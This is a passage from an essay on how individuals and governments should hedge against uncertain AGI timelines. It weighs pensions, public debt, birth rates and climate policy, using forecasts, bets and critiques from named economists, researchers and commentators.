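A given cut in takeover risk is therefore worth more when the future it protects is better. Forethought estimates that $V$ is 30–50% higher if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because an early, fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that $V$ is 55–90% higher for 2035 than for 2045, by which time authoritarian governments such as China's may have more influence. So a researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could cut it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

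Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage that. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years. People trying to raise $V$ probably have the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away, since $P$ is higher then and their improvements are more likely to survive. Forethought calls all this rough, and the estimates of $V$ depend on guesses about world politics in 2045. They also leave out the probability of each date, which has to be multiplied in afterwards.

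AGI arrives by 2045 in all three of Forethought's scenarios, so the leverage argument has little relevance to pensions. It matters mainly because money put into a pension can't also go to an urgent cause. A researcher can spend five years preparing for early AGI and still accept an employer's pension contributions.

### People with little to hedge with

In December 2025 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI alignment at OpenAI, tried to reassure young LessWrong readers in *You will be OK*. He wrote that if there is a probability X of doom that someone can't influence, they should focus on the remaining 1−X, which follows the same decision rule. He compared this to Americans and Russians going about their lives during the Cold War, and to people wearing a seatbelt and then not thinking about crashes.

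Several readers objected to the title, which reads as a promise. On 1 January Barak added that he was both predicting that AI would most likely improve nearly everyone's life enormously and proposing a working assumption for daily life. The assumption doesn't depend on the prediction, so a person who thinks doom is more likely than not can still follow it.

The better objection was about the 1−X. One young reader wrote that nobody could rule out either very little automation or almost complete automation, and that experts disagreed too much for a layperson to defer to them. Rich people hedge against that kind of uncertainty, but most young people can't afford to. They have to form their own view and bet on it, probably without a safety net. Another reader pointed out that Barak probably already had more savings than the reader could build up in a decade of normal life.

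Barak replied that he expected people's fortunes to be highly correlated, so that AI would turn out well for nearly everyone or badly for nearly everyone. He thought fast growth could also pay for a much larger welfare state, but he wasn't sure American politics would deliver one. If he is right about the correlation, young people lose little by being unable to hedge, because private preparation wouldn't change much. If AI instead makes some people rich and leaves others unemployed for years, preparation matters a lot, and those who need it most can't afford it. Some preparation, such as a medical degree, is also all-or-nothing. Barak accepted that he had addressed only part of people's worries.

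A researcher who put more than 80% on AGI before 2037 took a middle position in a list of practical advice posted to LessWrong in 2026. The researcher recommended taking the family trip to Italy now, since the money saved by skipping it will add less to your life if AGI makes you rich and nothing if it kills you. The researcher thought people in their thirties or younger should usually spend a dollar today rather than save it for after 2050, but should still keep an emergency fund and not max out their credit cards. The list also advised them to avoid motorcycles, because medical advances could let them live far longer than the usual 45 more years.

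Most of this advice would do little harm if AGI is late. The exception is the advice not to rush into having children, on the grounds that fertility treatment in the 2030s will make pregnancy in one's forties roughly as routine as it is now in one's thirties. A woman who waits for that reason is betting on a transformed future, and she could permanently lose the chance to have children if the treatments don't arrive.

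### Kaufman's three-year limit

In 2024 Kaufman was planning his private life around a modest change, but by August 2026 his advice was more urgent. In *AI Tweets* (2026), he told most people to plan for one to three more years in which they could contribute productively. He said that anyone hoping to improve one thing in order to improve another should consider a different plan if the result that mattered was more than three years away. But he also advised people not to live in a way that would leave them destitute if AI took longer.

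In the LessWrong discussion of *AI Tweets*, a commenter who campaigns for a pause in AI development had an even gloomier outlook but drew the opposite conclusion. They thought making very powerful AI safe would be extremely difficult, so most futures in which people survive are ones where countries have agreed to halt AI for a long time. The commenter argued that these fairly normal futures are the ones to plan for, so their partner was right to study for a doctorate in mathematics education.

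Suppose the commenter puts 10% on a lasting pause, 5% on AGI that goes well and 85% on death from AI. If people survive, the chance of a normal future is then two-thirds. But for decisions that involve giving something up now, such as paying into a pension, the relevant figure is the overall 10%, which is below the 15% needed to justify Ana's contribution in the first section. A doctorate likewise takes up years of someone's life before anyone knows which future is coming.

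Kaufman replied that there will be time for these things if the world gets a pause, and that until then more people should be trying to bring one about. This is a good answer for work that can wait, and perhaps for the doctorate. It is weaker for having children, and for saving, since someone who stops for five years has to pay in considerably more later. The commenter accepted that the partner wasn't trying to maximise expected value and saw nothing wrong with that.

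Another participant challenged Kaufman to bet on his forecast. If fewer than 50% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a job in August 2029, Kaufman's opponent donates $75 to a charity Kaufman chooses. Otherwise Kaufman donates $50 to one his opponent chooses. If $q$ is the probability that employment falls that far, Kaufman breaks even when

$$75q = 50(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{50}{125} = 40\%$$

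The bet favors Kaufman if his chance of winning is above 40%, and his opponent if it is below. Kaufman asked for better odds to cover human extinction or a collapse, in which he might be right about AI and still not win. The bet is void if the government hasn't published the figure by the end of 2029, so the 40% applies only to futures in which it has. The stakes are too small to reveal much about how confident either of them is, but the terms give them a way to check a vague claim about contributing productively.

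They chose the employment rate because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. In November 2026, for example, US unemployment fell to 4.0% even though the number of jobs shrank by 6,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to people leaving the workforce. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubts that the workforce is shrinking yet. He gives the employment rate for those aged 25 to 54 as 80.7%, unchanged from October. For Kaufman to win, that rate has to fall by more than 30 percentage points in 33 months, or nearly a point a month.

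Some forecasters had meanwhile come to expect much more of AI. Redwood Research predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person years, provided the results were easy and cheap to check. Kaufman wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development, and he expected the effect to compound as humans did less of the work.

If he is right, jobs could hold up until shortly before they disappear, and the 2026 figures would be of little use for predicting 2029. The delay between capable AI and lost jobs could also last many years, because employers and governments may be slow to change how they work. Someone deciding whether to pay into a pension needs to estimate that delay as well as when AGI will arrive.

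## 2025 and 2026: public debt, birth rates, climate, and the critics from outside

Governments, like individuals, have to guess how long normal life will last. Individuals can each choose whether to join a pension scheme, but governments decide for everyone. If Congress lets Social Security run short because its members expect AGI, a 40-year-old who doesn't expect AGI also gets a smaller pension, and may not earn enough to make up the difference.

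Drum's idea of insurance, applied to policy, means that governments should keep working on slow problems such as public debt and the birth rate as a hedge. If AI brings abundance, nobody will much miss the resources spent on them, but if it doesn't, neglecting them will have done great harm.

This understates the cost of the hedge. People pay for it today, and if AI does make everyone rich, they will have given up money when they needed it more. Suppose a tax rise lowers the country's well-being by 1 unit now and prevents a loss of 10 units in a normal future. It is worthwhile if the chance of a normal future is above 10%. If half the country agrees with Ana's 20% and half with Ben's 3%, the average is 11.5%, so the tax rise just passes, with an expected benefit of 1.15 units. But if the same money would do 1.5 units of good by preparing for mass job losses, the government should spend it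 on that. The same tradeoff applies to legislators' time. The policy hedge therefore works best for measures that need little money or legislative time, and for those that would also help in a transformed future.

### Public debt

In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner argues that a government shouldn't set its budget as though it expected to win a lottery. But he notes that many AI experts put the odds of winning close to 100%, and that some of those who disagree expect extinction. Neither group has much reason to worry about public debt. Sumner leans towards thinking superintelligence may not be possible soon.

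The lottery comparison works because lottery tickets nearly always lose. Someone with an 80% chance of winning could sensibly spend a little more in advance, though they shouldn't risk everything they have. So the comparison persuades only people who already think abundance is unlikely, or who think a debt crisis would be bad enough to justify the cost of preventing it.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider a more modest boom in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* They start from official projections in which US federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. They then add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which makes the economy about 16% larger by the end. Debt still rises, but only to 136% of GDP.

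Thirty of those 39 points arise because government spending grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security payments, for example, rise only with prices once a person has retired, so retirees fall behind workers when wages grow faster. Spending that Congress sets each year, such as defence and research, falls from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5%. Congress may not allow that decline, since such spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. Dynan and colleagues therefore warn that the improvement may be partly illusory. If all spending kept pace with GDP, the improvement would shrink to about 9 points, and debt would reach roughly 166%.

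Growth does so little by itself because of how debt builds up. If $b_t$ is this year's debt as a share of GDP, next year's is

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{1+r}{1+g}\,b_t + d$$

where $r$ is the interest rate, $g$ is the growth rate and $d$ is the deficit before interest, as a share of GDP. Faster growth raises $g$, but the projections assume that interest rates rise by about as much, so the fraction barely changes. If interest rates didn't rise at all, debt would be another 12 points lower.

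Dynan and colleagues do not model explosive growth. Their fastest scenario adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth, and they give no probabilities for their scenarios. Someone who expects AI to raise growth to 10% a year can accept all their figures and still think the debt will shrink. By the formula, ten years of such growth would cut debt from 101% of GDP to 47%, assuming 2% interest and no deficit before interest. If interest rates also rose to 10%, debt would stay at 101% of GDP, though a country 2.6 times as rich could pay it off much more easily.

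Dynan and colleagues close by advising governments to consider insurance, mainly against AI causing more disruption than expected. A government could start a small scheme to help displaced workers, or a small public fund that buys shares, and expand it if the harsher scenarios come true. It could also pass laws that trigger share purchases automatically if the portion of national income going to owners of capital rises above a set level. Waiting risks acting too late, as happened in the 2000s, when the US lost up to 2 million manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports and much of the policy discussion came after the damage had set in. Dynan and colleagues don't estimate the cost of this insurance, but they think it might be low, partly because workers will keep losing jobs to trade and technology anyway.

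A trigger could also help with the debt, although they don't propose one for that. Congress could pass tax rises now that start in 2032 unless growth has passed a set rate by then. People who expect AGI by 2030 would have little reason to object, and the government wouldn't later have to agree on whether AGI had arrived. But a future Congress could repeal the tax rises before anyone paid them.

The investor Peter Thiel argued in a June 2025 interview with *The New York Times* that Elon Musk's worry about the debt didn't fit with his forecasts about robots (quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution*). Musk had told him that the US would have a billion humanoid robots in ten years. Thiel answered that growth would then take care of the deficits, but Musk kept worrying. Thiel suggested that Musk might not have thought it through, might not expect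 the robots to change the economy so much, or might be very unsure of his forecast.

If Musk is very unsure, his worry is reasonable, because the debt matters if the robots are late. In February 2026 he gave a different explanation, saying the US was "1,000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*). iTiger's *Musk Issues Grave Warning* adds that he described his work on cutting federal spending as a way to buy time for them. That makes sense only if a debt crisis could come before the robots do. But the official projections show debt climbing over three decades, and Musk expected his billion robots within one decade.

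### Pensions

A month before he warned of bankruptcy, Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, reports that he expected AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and thought everyone would eventually have whatever they wanted. He admitted he was more optimistic than most. But if he is wrong about AI, people who took his advice will have no savings, in a country that he says can't pay its debts.

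The economist Allison Schrager (2026), in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, replied that saving is a hedge against an uncertain future. AI might resemble the railways and electricity, which transformed life while growth averaged just under 2% a year. It might be more powerful and speed up innovation itself. It might disappoint, causing markets to fall for years, or it might kill everyone. She thinks people need savings in every case but the last, which she considers too unlikely to plan a retirement around.

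Her argument is weakest about a future in which AI is very powerful. She says people would live longer and still want human carers, whose wages would rise. But Musk predicts that care and everything else will cost almost nothing, and she doesn't explain why that won't happen. She is most convincing about a future in which AI disappoints, because the government would then collect less tax and struggle to pay pensions just when people needed them. Shares would also have fallen, including those in her index fund. Someone saving in case AI disappoints should therefore keep some of the money out of shares whose prices depend on AI succeeding.

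Public pensions could run short even if AI makes the US richer. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2025), in *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, points out that payroll taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people. If AI lowers wages as a share of the economy, both programmes could run out of money sooner. Congress could fix this by taxing something else, but it would have to pass a law. Planning for public pensions is therefore useful in some transformed futures as well as the normal one.

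### Birth rates

Low fertility is an even slower problem. A child born in 2027 will start paying taxes in the late 2040s, and on Ben's forecast there is about a 6% chance that AGI still won't exist by 2047. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that 2100 "is not a real year" and that thinking about it is a mistake. He gave a 5–10% chance of getting through the century without AI or genetic engineering transforming the world.

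Most of his essay, though, is about why falling birth rates would be bearable in a normal future. He uses projections in which the US grows from about 330 million people to 430 million by 2100, mostly through immigration, while China shrinks from 1.4 billion to 800 million and Japan from 125 million to 70 million. He notes that China and Japan would still have more people than they did in the early 1900s, but accepts that ageing would burden the young or force people to retire later. Sumner, who is usually sceptical of population panics, is more worried. He can't find a good reason to think the pessimists are wrong, and thinks birth rates may fall further.

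Alexander also found it strange to fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment caused by AI, and said people had to choose. Anyone predicting a single future does have to choose, but a government that sees a 30% chance of a shortage and a 40% chance of mass unemployment has good reason to prepare for both.

People who expect AGI soon disagree about whether to hedge against low birth rates. Some think low fertility deserves some effort because it would matter a great deal if they were wrong about AGI. Others reply that even if AGI took forty years instead of four, it would still arrive before the world's population had shrunk much. This is a good reply to fears that low fertility will cause human extinction. It is less reassuring for countries such as Japan, where ageing is already a problem, and it wouldn't apply if governments agreed to a lasting halt to AI.

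A hedge also has to work, and governments have had trouble changing birth rates. Sumner notes that China's rate was already plunging before the one-child policy began in 1980, then rose and did not fall back to its 1980 level until 1993. Experts doubt that China's current efforts to encourage births will do much. If they are right, spending heavily on those efforts is a poor hedge even for someone sure that the future will be normal. Spending on childcare is easier to justify because it helps parents now.

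### Climate

Asked about AI's energy use in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the world wouldn't meet its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", according to Business Insider. Rather than hedge, he would bet on AI solving the problem, since holding AI back would still leave the problem unsolved. Elsayed-Ali (2025) calls such predictions wildly optimistic and notes that emissions from Google and Microsoft have surged while both companies promote AI as a tool for sustainability.

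Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds some warming, so missing a climate goal by a little is better than missing it by a lot. Schmidt reasons as if all that matters is whether the world meets the goal. His bet on AI would also do more harm if it failed than neglecting the debt for a few years would. The extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries, and people would not have the technology that was supposed to deal with it.

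Yglesias opposes trying to ban data centres to meet climate targets. He would tax pollution instead and cut other taxes, so governments would not face such a stark choice between AI and the climate. He admits he already favoured policies like this ten or fifteen years ago, but here that is a strength, because a pollution tax reduces emissions if AI stalls and encourages cleaner power for data centres if it doesn't.

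### Lost attention

Several critics from outside AI safety have objected to the attitude behind bets like Schmidt's. They argue that expecting AGI makes people lose interest in other problems, that policies built on an early AGI date do damage if the date is wrong, and that talk of AGI serves the AI industry.

Dan Wang, who studies Chinese technology, writes in his annual essay, *2025 letter*, that after he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, someone at a party told him not to worry about the future of manufacturing because AI would solve it. At another party, someone said the same about climate change. He thinks people are losing interest in the problems of the next five or ten years because they expect superintelligence to have changed everything by then. Wang says he is not sceptical of AI, but he believes there will be a long future beyond 2027 and wants the US to build more power capacity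 and revive its manufacturing.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has a similar complaint about politics. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything seems to deserve priority over everything else. It also thinks the prospect of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of existing AI.

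Two remarks at parties don't show how common the attitude is. The best experiments on a related question are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online surveys in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In one survey, their readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests,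 and the effect did not appear in the larger survey that followed.

These results count against the idea that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. They don't settle Wang's charge, because he is describing people who have spent years around AI, and reading five headlines can't reproduce that experience. Hoes and Gilardi also focused on other harms from AI, whereas Wang is concerned about manufacturing and the climate. Their first survey did ask how important other social issues were, but the main article doesn't report the result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that individual concern is weak evidence of where institutions direct their funding and regulation.

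Some loss of attention may also be justified. Yglesias thought concern about AI might overshadow many of today's issues by 2028, and he wanted politicians to think about it much harder. But the questions he wanted them to study included how to tax an economy that needs less labour and how to keep Social Security solvent. People who understand pensions and taxes are useful for that work, so a government that ignored those subjects would also be worse prepared for AGI.

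### Damage if the date is wrong

In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell worried about harm that is harder to undo than a few years of lost interest in a problem, which is often reversible. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the effort Musk led in 2025 to cut the US federal government. Before it got going, Farrell told someone close to it that tearing out the government's capacity to make decisions would harm the country. As Farrell paraphrased it in March 2025, the person replied, so what, "We'll have AGI by late 2026."

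Farrell argues that such cuts follow once people believe AGI is close. They would reason that if a data centre will soon hold a country's worth of geniuses, the government doesn't need expensive agencies to decide which scientists to fund. Under the decision rule, the cuts are a very bad bet even for someone fairly confident of the date. Keeping the agencies a few years too long would waste some money, but closing them too early would lose staff and knowledge that take many years to replace. As of late 2026, the US government still needs people to run it, whether or not today's AI counts as AGI.

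The cuts don't follow as naturally as Farrell suggests, though. Someone who expects AGI in two years could just as well want a stronger government, with more experts to test dangerous systems and help people who lose their jobs. His evidence about motives is also thin, and he has since been careful about how much to blame on AGI. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi write that AGI claims seem to have been one influence on the cuts. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, he writes that he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had been reading the online manifestos that inspired some of the others. Musk's own explanation, that he was buying time for AI to rescue the budget, also implies that AI might take a while.

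Wang sees a similar risk in US limits on selling advanced chips to China. The limits push Chinese companies to develop their own chips, which matters a lot if the contest lasts for decades but barely matters if the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world within a few years. Wang doubts that a short lead would be decisive, partly because China is not years behind.

### Who gains from the bet

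AI Now's third complaint is that companies profit from the belief that AGI is always about to arrive, because it keeps investors paying for data centres. The institute thinks people who warn of extinction reinforce this belief, since they too describe AI as enormously powerful. Gary Marcus argues in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt also stands to profit, because he has a large stake in companies building AI.

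*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT's success attracted the money and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about extinction. It accepts that executives who ask to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms, as could very abstract talk of future systems.

A financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, and Ana's friends wouldn't learn anything about AGI from knowing who owned which shares. The interest matters more when someone proposes risking other people's money or safety. If AI fulfils Schmidt's hopes, its owners will do very well, but if it doesn't, the extra warming will mostly affect people who never owned any of it.
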